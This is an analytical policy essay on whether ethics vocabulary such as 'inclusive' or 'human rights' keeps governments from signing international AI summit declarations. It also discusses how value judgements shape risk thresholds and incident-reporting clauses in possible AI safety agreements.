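One obvious objection to a combined text is that every value word gives some government another reason to block it. In a simple model, each of *k* disputed words has the same independent probability *p* of provoking a veto, so the text avoids a veto with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With an illustrative *p* of 10 per cent, a text with five such words has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding a veto, and one with ten has a 35 per cent chance.

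Real objections are correlated, though. A government that dislikes "diversity" will often dislike "gender" and "inclusive" too, so once a draft contains one of these words, adding the others raises the risk by less. In the extreme case, where a single government objects to all ten words or to none, the draft is accepted 90 per cent of the time whether it contains one of them or all ten. Removing one word would then achieve almost nothing, and a negotiator would have to remove the whole group to reduce the risk.

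The Council of Europe's experience also counts against the simple version of the objection. Hoxtell reports that the hardest disputes were over companies and national security, both questions about whom the treaty binds. A safety treaty would raise the same questions. But the states in those talks had largely accepted the values beforehand, so the convention can't show how a negotiation over the same words would go between the United States and China.

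A better argument for a single agreement is that including a disputed word can also attract states. Including "access" might win the support of fifty developing countries and lose that of one rich country. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which states the agreement needs. It would be a bad exchange for limits on the most capable models, but probably a good one for a rule on how governments use AI to decide welfare claims.

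Under their present governments, the United States and China may find "sovereignty" the easiest value word to agree on, though either could later cite it to turn away an inspector.

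## Is it the wording that keeps states from signing?

Supporters of different drafting approaches disagree on four questions: whether wording is what stops states from signing, whether a safety commitment can be stated without value judgements, whether vague or narrow texts last, and what states lose when ethics language is removed. The question about wording comes first because a redraft will not bring in governments that stay out for other reasons.

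People who blame the wording usually cite two American decisions. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a statement in Paris that called for "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. A year later it endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained neither word. The rival explanation is that governments judge a text by what it would oblige them to do and which institutions it would strengthen. On that view, the United States endorsed the New Delhi text because it contained almost no commitments.

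### Five texts from four summits

The summits have produced five main texts, none of them legally binding. The first is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seoul produced two. The leaders' session issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), and the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) followed the next day. The other two are the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, which AI Impact Summit (2026) gives with its list of endorsers.

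The counts below cover whole words in the body of each text, including section headings but not titles, footnotes or lists of signatories. "Inclusivity" does not count as "inclusive", nor "ethics" as "ethical", but the "Sustainable" in "Sustainable Development Goals" does count. The Paris figures come from the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that EU delegations received three days before the summit. Negotiators later replaced a sentence about mapping AI governance but left these seven words unchanged.

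| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 29 | 11 | 28 | 61 | 89 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most concrete undertaking | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Support AI safety institutes and their cooperation | Work on thresholds for severe risk, aiming for proposals before Paris | A public-interest AI platform and observatories on jobs and energy | None; it takes note of voluntary schemes |
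| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "security" | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| "ethical" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "bias" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sustainable" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The endorsers include international organisations such as the EU. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in 2024. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsers for New Delhi.

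Word counts are a crude measure. "Security" appears in Bletchley only in the phrase "food security", and one of its six uses in the Seoul ministers' statement is in the name of the UN Security Council. That statement is also the longest of the five, which raises its counts.

The table shows that the two refusing countries have no long-standing objection to these words. At Bletchley both accepted "inclusive" six times and "human rights" three times. Both countries changed government between Bletchley and Paris. The new American administration was known to dislike some of the vocabulary, but Britain's new Labour ministers had no obvious reason to object to "inclusive".

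China's record doesn't fit the theory that wording keeps states from signing. China accepted "human rights" at Bletchley and again in Paris, but signed neither Seoul text. The Seoul leaders' declaration mentions "democratic values", which might explain one absence. The ministers' statement does not, and it uses fewer of the disputed ethics words than the Bletchley text. But it has the most specific passages on danger in the series, naming help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. That detail may have put Beijing off, or its relations with the hosts may have, but the texts alone don't establish which.

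### What had gone from New Delhi by 10 February

Negotiators had either removed "safety" from the New Delhi declaration or never included it by the time EU delegations received the draft of 10 February. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and to building trust but does not use the word "safety". All seven counts are the same as in the final version.

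The draft is labelled "revised", so an earlier version presumably existed. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons". It also says inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address to the summit. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, so it probably didn't object to "inclusive". DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened the text but doesn't name the government responsible. The United States is the most likely candidate, but only the drafts from before 10 February could show who asked for which changes.

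The declaration kept much of the meaning of the missing words. Its endorsers recognise the importance of affordable access to AI for "all countries" and of energy-efficient AI, which covers part of what people mean by "inclusive" and "sustainable". India also put some of the missing words into other documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI and items on child safety and climate. The declaration mentions none of these three, so a government could endorse it without taking a position on them.

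Governments that care about the missing words signed anyway, including the EU and all 27 of its members. According to DGA Group, the EU did withhold support from some of the summit's initiatives, but it did so because it thought they duplicated work at the UN. India seems to have lost no European signatures by leaving the words out. France had kept them in the Paris declaration, and the United States did not sign. This is a practical argument for omitting them from a non-binding declaration, even for a drafter who is unsure why the United States declined. The argument may not apply to a treaty, where the EU would have more to lose by giving up "human rights".

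### Britain's complaint

British officials complained that the Paris statement contained too little. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson who said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street said the text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security".

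Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the main reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July and wrote that Britain had "agreed with much of" the text. Her letter contains the word "security" four times but not the word "safety". Neither she nor the spokesperson objected to "inclusive", and Britain signed a side text on sustainability at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

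Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration makes its official explanation for not signing the Paris statement harder to accept. The New Delhi declaration has less about global governance than the Paris statement. On security, its endorsers agree that better understanding "remains important" and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, but none of this answers a hard question about national security.

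Ministers may have been satisfied because the text had a passage on security, whereas the Paris statement has only the adjective "secure". They may also have found it easier to sign once Washington had. Days before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* quoted an expert who thought Britain should consider refusing if the United States was likely to refuse. The idea had therefore been raised, but the quote doesn't show that ministers acted on it.

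Some evidence suggests that the complaint about practical clarity was sincere. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that Britain's delegate urged the members of the new scientific panel to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. If Britain had used "practical clarity" only as an excuse in Paris, it would have had little reason to ask for it again a year later.

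### What Washington objected to in Paris

The United States declined to explain its refusal to sign, according to the Law Gazette, so the usual account of its reasons depends on press reports. *AI summit in Paris*, a heise online article citing Politico, attributes the decision to phrases calling for sustainable and inclusive AI. American officials had, according to a newspaper report on Storyfa, pushed France to remove such language, but France kept it.

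Transformer had also predicted trouble based on a leaked draft, because the draft emphasized "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". The correct forecast is some evidence that the wording mattered, but anyone who expected the new administration to refuse multilateral texts in general would have made the same forecast.

CSIS also mentions a reported American complaint about the statement's emphasis on multilateralism. This complaint matters because it relates to a specific commitment in the text. In the version of 7 February, the participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" the UN's dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel, both of which the Trump administration later opposed. The Paris statement therefore combined disputed words with support for disputed institutions, and a state's refusal to sign the whole text does not show which was decisive.

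### The vocabulary of the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its national AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. The plan requires the Commerce Department to revise the AI Risk Management Framework issued by NIST, the American standards agency. The revision must remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

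The deletions are probably the best evidence that the administration cares about vocabulary for its own sake. Concern about sovereignty can't explain them, because the framework is voluntary American guidance and keeping the words would give no foreign government or UN body power over the United States. However, officials may also have disliked the policies that companies adopted in response to the words.

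A drafter could treat the plan as a rough guide to what the administration will accept. In the plan, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published with experts' notes, the White House says it wants AI systems that are "trustworthy" and "free from ideological bias", and wants to monitor AI for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The administration should therefore have little trouble accepting "trustworthy", but would probably accept "bias" only if it could mean political slant. It also uses the word "safe". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites White House guidance from April 2025 that tells federal agencies to favour AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

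The plan objects to both the values and the rules that international bodies promote. It says many of these bodies have advocated burdensome regulation, or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas contrary to American values, and that Chinese companies have influenced others. It directs American diplomats to promote approaches that favour innovation and to counter Chinese influence. Removing ethics language would address the complaint about cultural agendas, but a purely technical text could still be burdensome, and one that China supported might still look suspicious.

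### Does the substance decide?

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He described the UN's Global Dialogue as one of the forums that maintain an "atmosphere of fear". The United States then endorsed the declaration.

Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new governing bodies, which would explain both facts. The New Delhi text suits such a policy. It uses "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris text and never in the three earlier texts. Its endorsers merely "take note" of an initiative six times, which does not commit them to join it. They also promise to respect "national sovereignty", and they do not mention the UN panel or dialogue.

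Critics of the declaration drew a similar conclusion. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute calls it "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American endorsement showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The text also seems to have required little, since Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed it.

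Kratsios also gave a reason to doubt that new words alone would satisfy Washington. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but he was not sure that the change was much more than "cosmetic". If the US had objected only to the labels, he would presumably have been happier with the change.

However, if only substance counts, the American refusal to sign in Paris is hard to explain. The Paris statement imposed no binding duty either, and its main projects were a platform that its founding members had already launched and some observatories to collect information. Something else must have mattered, either the vocabulary or the sentence about the UN.

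Part of Kratsios's speech suggests that objections to wording are partly about substance. "Ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity," he said, become excuses for bureaucracy and centralised control. On this account, a word is objectionable because officials may later use it to justify rules. Since drafters reuse agreed language, a government might refuse "equity" in a non-binding declaration to keep it out of a binding treaty. A synonym would help only until people associated it with the same rules.

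### The votes on the UN panel

American conduct at the UN offers a partial test of whether wording is the obstacle, because the same administration responded to two UN documents, one with ethics language and one that was only a list of names.

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the scientific panel and the dialogue. The resolution referred to human rights and to the Sustainable Development Goals, which an American diplomat had rejected in the Assembly five months earlier. The United States let it pass without a vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American objection. At the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, so it was evidently willing to object alone.

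When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States this time requested a recorded vote. It lost by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to its core missions and not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She listed human rights among those missions, so the phrase "human rights" was evidently not what she objected to.

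Ukraine abstained because it was worried about a Russian nominee's links to the Russian state. Neither explanation concerned contested words. A week later, the United States, Paraguay and Ukraine were all listed as endorsers in New Delhi.

These decisions can be set beside the summit texts:

| The present US administration's response | Summit declaration | Decision on the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
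| Ethics language in the text | Paris, 2025: refused | Resolution creating the panel, 2025: let it pass |
| No ethics language in the text | New Delhi, 2026: endorsed | Appointment of members, 2026: voted against |

The summit column suggests that wording matters, since the United States accepted the text without the disputed words. The UN column suggests otherwise, since there the United States openly objected to the institution. Yet it did not ask for a vote when the Assembly created the panel in August, which is odd if the institution was the problem. Perhaps the administration had not yet decided how strongly it objected, or preferred to wait until the panel was about to begin work. Letting a resolution pass is also a smaller step than signing a declaration, so the silence in August shouldn't count as approval.

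The decisions suggest that removing ethics language can help with a text that requires little of states, but will not win American support for a UN institution the administration opposes. The Paris entry is still the weak point in this evidence, because the Paris statement also endorsed that institution.

### Other things that changed between the summits

Both the wording and the Trump administration's stage in office changed between Paris and New Delhi, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the wording. According to Worldcrunch, the Paris statement was the first international document that governments had drafted since Donald Trump's return to office. New officials inherited a text that other governments had been negotiating for weeks, and they may have wanted to show a break with their predecessors. By February 2026, the administration had a published strategy and a year's experience.

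The hosts differed too. In Paris, JD Vance attacked European regulation of American companies, and signing a French-led text the same day would have been hard to reconcile with that speech. In New Delhi, the United States was seeking closer ties with India. The two countries signed their own declaration, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined an American initiative on AI supply chains. In his speech, Kratsios presented a programme for exporting American AI. A declaration about wider access to AI suited that programme, because countries can get access by buying from American companies.

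India's government also delayed the release of the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today. Only about 30 countries attended the Bletchley summit, so its 29 endorsers were nearly everyone present. The rise from 29 to 89 is therefore better evidence of who was invited and how hard the host tried than of whether the later wording was easier to accept.

The most serious limitation is that none of the summit texts contained a binding duty. The Seoul ministers came closest when they planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris statement did not mention those thresholds. Nobody can tell from the summits whether the United States or China would accept a demanding safety duty in wording they liked, because no host has offered them one.

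### Evidence that would settle it

Bracketed drafts that name the delegation behind each change would help most. The Paris drafts could show whether American negotiators asked France to delete "inclusive", the commitment to the UN bodies, or both. If France had offered to delete only the disputed words and the United States had still refused to sign, that would seriously weaken the wording explanation. New Delhi drafts from before 10 February could show whether "safety" was removed at American request and whether the United States made its endorsement depend on the removal.

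Drafts would still leave some doubt about a delegation's motives. Delegations sometimes demand the removal of a word they would accept, so that they can concede the point later in exchange for something they want more.

Votes on separate passages would show a state's objections more publicly. General Assembly rules allow a delegation to ask for a separate vote on part of a resolution. If the United States voted against a paragraph on inclusion but then supported the whole resolution, it would be clear that it disliked the word but did not consider it decisive. If it supported every paragraph except one creating a new body, and then rejected the whole resolution, the new body would be a more likely reason than the wording.

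A summit host could test the question more directly by offering one duty in two wordings. Take this invented clause:

> To protect human rights and promote inclusive AI, each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that an AI system in its territory has entered computers without permission.

The plain version would omit the preamble and begin at "each party". A government that accepted this version but refused the longer one would be objecting to the extra words, or to what it feared they might lead to. A government that refused both would probably be objecting to the duty. The host should offer the plain version first, because a delegation that dislikes the duty may find it more convenient to blame the preamble.

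To compare duties, drafters would have to keep the same plain wording and attach it first to a voluntary exchange of information, then to the 24-hour notice. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If it offered the New Delhi wording again with a real duty attached, the American and Chinese replies would be more informative than another declaration that takes note of voluntary schemes.

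## Can a safety commitment avoid value judgements?

A clause that only requires notice when an AI system enters computers without permission contains no evaluative words, but an official applying it still has to judge how much evidence of a break-in is enough. For example, the official may have logs that are evidence, but not proof, that an AI agent got into a hospital's network. Waiting for proof may delay the warning until it is too late, but if the official reports every suspicion, the other government may stop reading the reports.

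The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. A careful tester demands much stronger evidence before passing the drug.

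Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, defends the same conclusion but argues that although values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, they can't count as evidence. For example, wanting a model to be safe gives a government no more reason to believe that it is.

One reply is that scientists could report only probabilities and leave the decision to officials. Rudner answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on imperfect evidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's reasoning but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments. For example, an adviser who must label a danger "low" or "high" has to choose one for a borderline result, and each label risks a different mistake.

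AI companies have already had to make this kind of choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describes how several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models. Someone else with the same test results could have insisted on waiting until tests ruled out that risk. Which policy is better depends partly on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one.

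### The two errors as a formula

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm from missing a real danger and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose one government thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should order a shutdown once the probability of danger passes 1 per cent. Another thinks a missed danger is only four times as bad, so it should wait until the probability passes 20 per cent. If tests put the probability at 10 per cent, the first government orders a shutdown and the second does nothing, though they agree on all the evidence.

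Writing figures into a treaty doesn't remove the choice. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths with a 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths in both cases, but three reasonable-looking triggers treat them differently:

| Trigger | 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 expected deaths | Covered | Covered |
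| Any chance of 10,000 or more deaths | Covered | Not covered |
| At least a 1 per cent chance of 500 or more deaths | Not covered | Covered |

A government might fear the larger disaster more because 100,000 deaths could overwhelm a country's hospitals and perhaps its political system. Another might worry more about the likelier one because, with ten independent systems of each kind, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent for the common danger and 1 per cent for the rare one. Using expected deaths as the trigger means treating 100,000 deaths at once as exactly 100 times as bad as 1,000, which is a value judgement that no measurement can settle.

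### One clause in four drafts

These invented drafts show what happens to the judgements as a notification clause becomes more exact.

> Draft 1: Each party shall promptly notify the others of any serious AI incident in its territory.

> Draft 2: Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has caused deaths, a major failure of essential services or a large financial loss.

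> Draft 3: Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has caused (a) ten or more deaths, (b) a failure of electricity, water or emergency calls affecting 100,000 or more people for at least six hours, or (c) financial losses of $100 million or more.

Draft 4 keeps the text of draft 3 and adds "as measured under the Technical Annex". The annex reads:

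> A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the event. Fines and falls in share prices do not count as financial losses. An AI system counts as the cause if the evidence makes this at least 50 per cent probable. A committee of experts from all parties may revise these rules each year.

| Draft | Judgement the official no longer makes | Judgement moved into a number | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
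| 1 | None | None | The official on duty |
| 2 | Whether other harms, such as violations of rights, are serious | How fast "promptly" is | Negotiators, though the official still judges "major" and "large" |
| 3 | Whether special circumstances make a small incident serious | How many deaths, disrupted lives and dollars are enough | Negotiators |
| 4 | Which deaths and losses to count | How sure the official must be that AI was the cause | The annex's drafters, then the expert committee |

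The official has less to decide with each draft, mostly because other people have already decided it. In draft 2, the negotiators chose which harms count, and they could have chosen a different list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference in Beijing, includes "infringement of rights" among the harms that make an event an AI incident, along with injury, property loss and damage to infrastructure. Draft 2 omits infringement of rights, so if faulty facial recognition led police to arrest thousands of innocent people, their government would not have to tell anyone.

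Draft 3 treats ten deaths and a $100 million loss as equal grounds for a report. A $50 million loss would not count, though it could be a national emergency for a small island state. The draft also covers only harm that has already happened. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen below all three figures, although it is the sort of warning other governments want. Drafters could add break-ins, but they would then have to decide whether an incident without victims deserves a report and how many false alarms to accept in return for such warnings.

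The third rule in the annex to draft 4 raises Rudner's problem again, although the annex looks technical. By the formula above, a 50 per cent standard is right only if a missed incident and a false alarm are equally bad. Few governments would believe that when the message takes almost no effort to send. If the expert committee lowered the figure to 10 per cent, it would be making a policy decision, whether or not its members saw it that way.

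Even so, draft 4 is no worse than draft 1. Two governments are much more likely to apply draft 4 the same way, which is the second survival test, and an official can't quietly decide that an embarrassing incident was not "serious". But governments that join later inherit figures they did not help choose.

### The Seoul companies' thresholds

AI companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds, but the agreement gave no figures for them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the voluntary commitments, which more companies had signed up to by February 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company would publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless it took protective measures. The company would not develop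 or deploy a model if those measures could not keep the risk below the threshold.

The promises concerned "severe" risks. "Severe" describes the size of a harm, while calling a risk "intolerable" means deciding not to accept it. The promises left that decision to each company, much as draft 1 leaves it to the official on duty.

Many of the companies that signed in Seoul did write the safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve. None is from a Chinese company, although Zhipu had signed. It was the first Chinese company to do so, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024).

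The policies agree more than the open wording suggests. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that all three track much the same dangers: biological threats, cyberattacks and AI that carries out AI development on its own. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* uses a similar list, but its third item is loss of control. These companies compete, and no treaty defined "severe" for them, so their agreement is some evidence that the choice of dangers isn't very controversial, at least among American developers.

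They are much less exact about how much danger to accept. All three companies in the comparison promise to reduce risks to "acceptable levels". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) describes OpenAI's commitment to pause if its safeguards cannot "adequately" address the risks, but finds no public safety plan from the company with numbers in it. Like "intolerable", "adequately" leaves open how much risk to accept.

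Where figures exist, they vary widely. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi, quotes the company's aim of preparing for new risks of "severe harm", which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI and California's legislators had access to much the same science, but the company was guiding its own precautions while the legislators were imposing legal duties, and the purpose affects where it makes sense to set the threshold.

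Governments have not yet replaced the companies' thresholds with common ones, though they planned at Seoul to develop them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The agency would then have to decide what is tolerable, which would at least make the decision more public. In Europe, the list of dangers is wider. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy that draws on the EU's code of practice, includes harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

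### Scientists who leave the decision to others

Scientists can avoid some of these disputes by describing a risk and leaving governments to decide what to do about it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report openly takes this approach and makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves policymakers to weigh these two risks, which are Rudner's two errors.

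Its writers still had to choose what to assess. The 2025 edition had covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. After consultation, the writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did this to focus on the areas of greatest uncertainty and to complement the UN's scientific panel. But they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so the new scope does not separate technical dangers from social ones. A reader could reasonably ask why it includes lost jobs but not discrimination.

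The narrower scope did not obviously attract more governments either. Those that nominated advisers include China but not the United States. A government can also support narrow science while holding a broad view of safety. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion".

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is narrower still. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from Tsinghua University, OpenAI, Anthropic and several government institutes, met in April 2025 to agree on what needs study. The text excludes policy research and makes "no claims whatsoever" that its definitions are better than others. Such a disclaimer is useful to a drafter because a participant could accept the glossary for one document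 without conceding anything about what the words mean elsewhere.

Testing an AI system still involves value judgements, because researchers can't test whether it behaves as it should without some account of how it should behave. People often disagree about that. Song and colleagues call this disagreement a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they think accepted procedures such as voting can manage it. They also say that even competitors may gain from sharing their work on carefully defined risk thresholds.

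A second meeting, with 13 countries present, produced an updated text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which says it is "not a policy document". Yet one of its priorities is to pair "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Suppose such a study found that a model raised novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 5 to 15 per cent. The study would supply both figures, but somebody would still have to judge whether the increase was acceptable. Nobody asked the participants to make that judgement, which is partly why they could agree so widely.

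### "Anquan" and China's list of risks

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and readers have to infer the meaning from context. Sheehan notes that some analysts translate it as "safety/security" when they can't tell. For years, he writes, Communist Party leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and seemed to have national security and sovereign control in mind. When the Party called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, it placed the sentence near passages on food, drugs and biosafety, which suggests a concern with large accidents and public health.

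Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observe in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use "safety" and "security" interchangeably even in English. An English-speaking negotiator can at least insist on one of the two words, but the Chinese version of the text may lose the distinction.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 shows how much the word "safety" can include. A standards committee and an emergency response centre, both under the country's internet regulator, released it in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it covers risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, and risks from particular applications. A third class, new in this version, covers wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and the amplification of bias. The framework also grades risks on five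 levels, from low to extremely serious.

The framework lists nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights its warnings that terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. American companies track very similar risks. But the framework also treats bias and energy use as safety matters, while the International AI Safety Report no longer covers bias or environmental effects.

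The framework is not binding. China's binding rules have so far dealt mainly with political content, and here states use the same word, "safety", but disagree about what it covers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, that lists 31 main "safety and security" risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write a sample set of questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

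A Chinese official could therefore sincerely call a chatbot's praise of Taiwan's democracy a safety failure, and an American official would refuse to discuss it. If a treaty required notice of "AI safety incidents", each could claim that the text supported their position. A list of events like the one in draft 3 avoids this dispute in both languages by leaving out political content, but Beijing would have to accept that omission.

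Even technical phrases need checking. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. It proposed that the term apply when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition is close to the UN panel's definition, but the first is far broader and would cover a chatbot's arithmetic error. The glossary also quotes Framework 2.0 on "loss of control" over knowledge of weapons, which American researchers would normally call misuse.

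### When governments share the value

Rudner's argument shows that a threshold contains a value judgement, but not that governments disagree about it. Nearly every government wants to avoid mass death, so a clause on engineered pandemics can rest on a value judgement without causing disagreement. The overlap between Framework 2.0 and the American companies' policies supports this, and so does the 2026 Singapore text, which includes research on keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data. That priority rests on a moral judgement that no delegation is likely to contest.

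Governments that agree about *M*, the harm from a missed danger, can still disagree about *F*, the harm from a false alarm. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The word for security is again *anquan*, so in Chinese a speaker can invoke safety as a reason not to slow down. American officials who fear losing the AI race to China reason similarly, so both groups would consider stopping a harmless model a serious harm.

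How much this matters depends on the duty. In the earlier example, the two governments split over whether to shut down a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. An unnecessary notification does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown. If one government thinks a missed notification is 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary one, and the other thinks it is 999 times as bad, the first will notify once the chance of danger reaches 0.01 per cent and the second once it reaches 0.1 per cent. Their values still differ by a factor of ten, but both would send a notification about the model in the example.

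This supports starting with duties to inform, as Washington and Beijing did with their incident channel. The calculation slightly understates the drawbacks of such duties, because revealing a leading company's failure to a rival has disadvantages for the sender. The calculation also suggests that the dispute over values will get harder as commitments get stricter, even if nobody adds ethical language.

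### A test with the same incidents

Governments could find out how far they disagree by classifying the same incidents separately. American and Chinese officials might each receive 40 short case descriptions, some real and some invented, and mark which ones they would have to report under draft 1, then under draft 3. The cases should include political content, rights violations, break-ins without damage, and unlikely events that could kill very large numbers of people.

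Raw agreement would overstate the result, since two officials tossing coins would agree about half the time. Statisticians usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If each side marks half of the 40 cases as reportable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. Agreement on 30 cases then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5, and agreement on 38 gives 0.9.

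Which cases the officials disagree about would be more informative than how many. If governments share the values that matter, they should agree about the deadliest cases even when the draft uses the word "serious". If their disagreements under draft 1 are mostly about chatbots and political speech, a list of events would solve most of the problem. If they split over the unlikely disasters, they disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and better definitions won't help much. The organisers should state the probability of harm in each case, so that any disagreement is about values and not the evidence.

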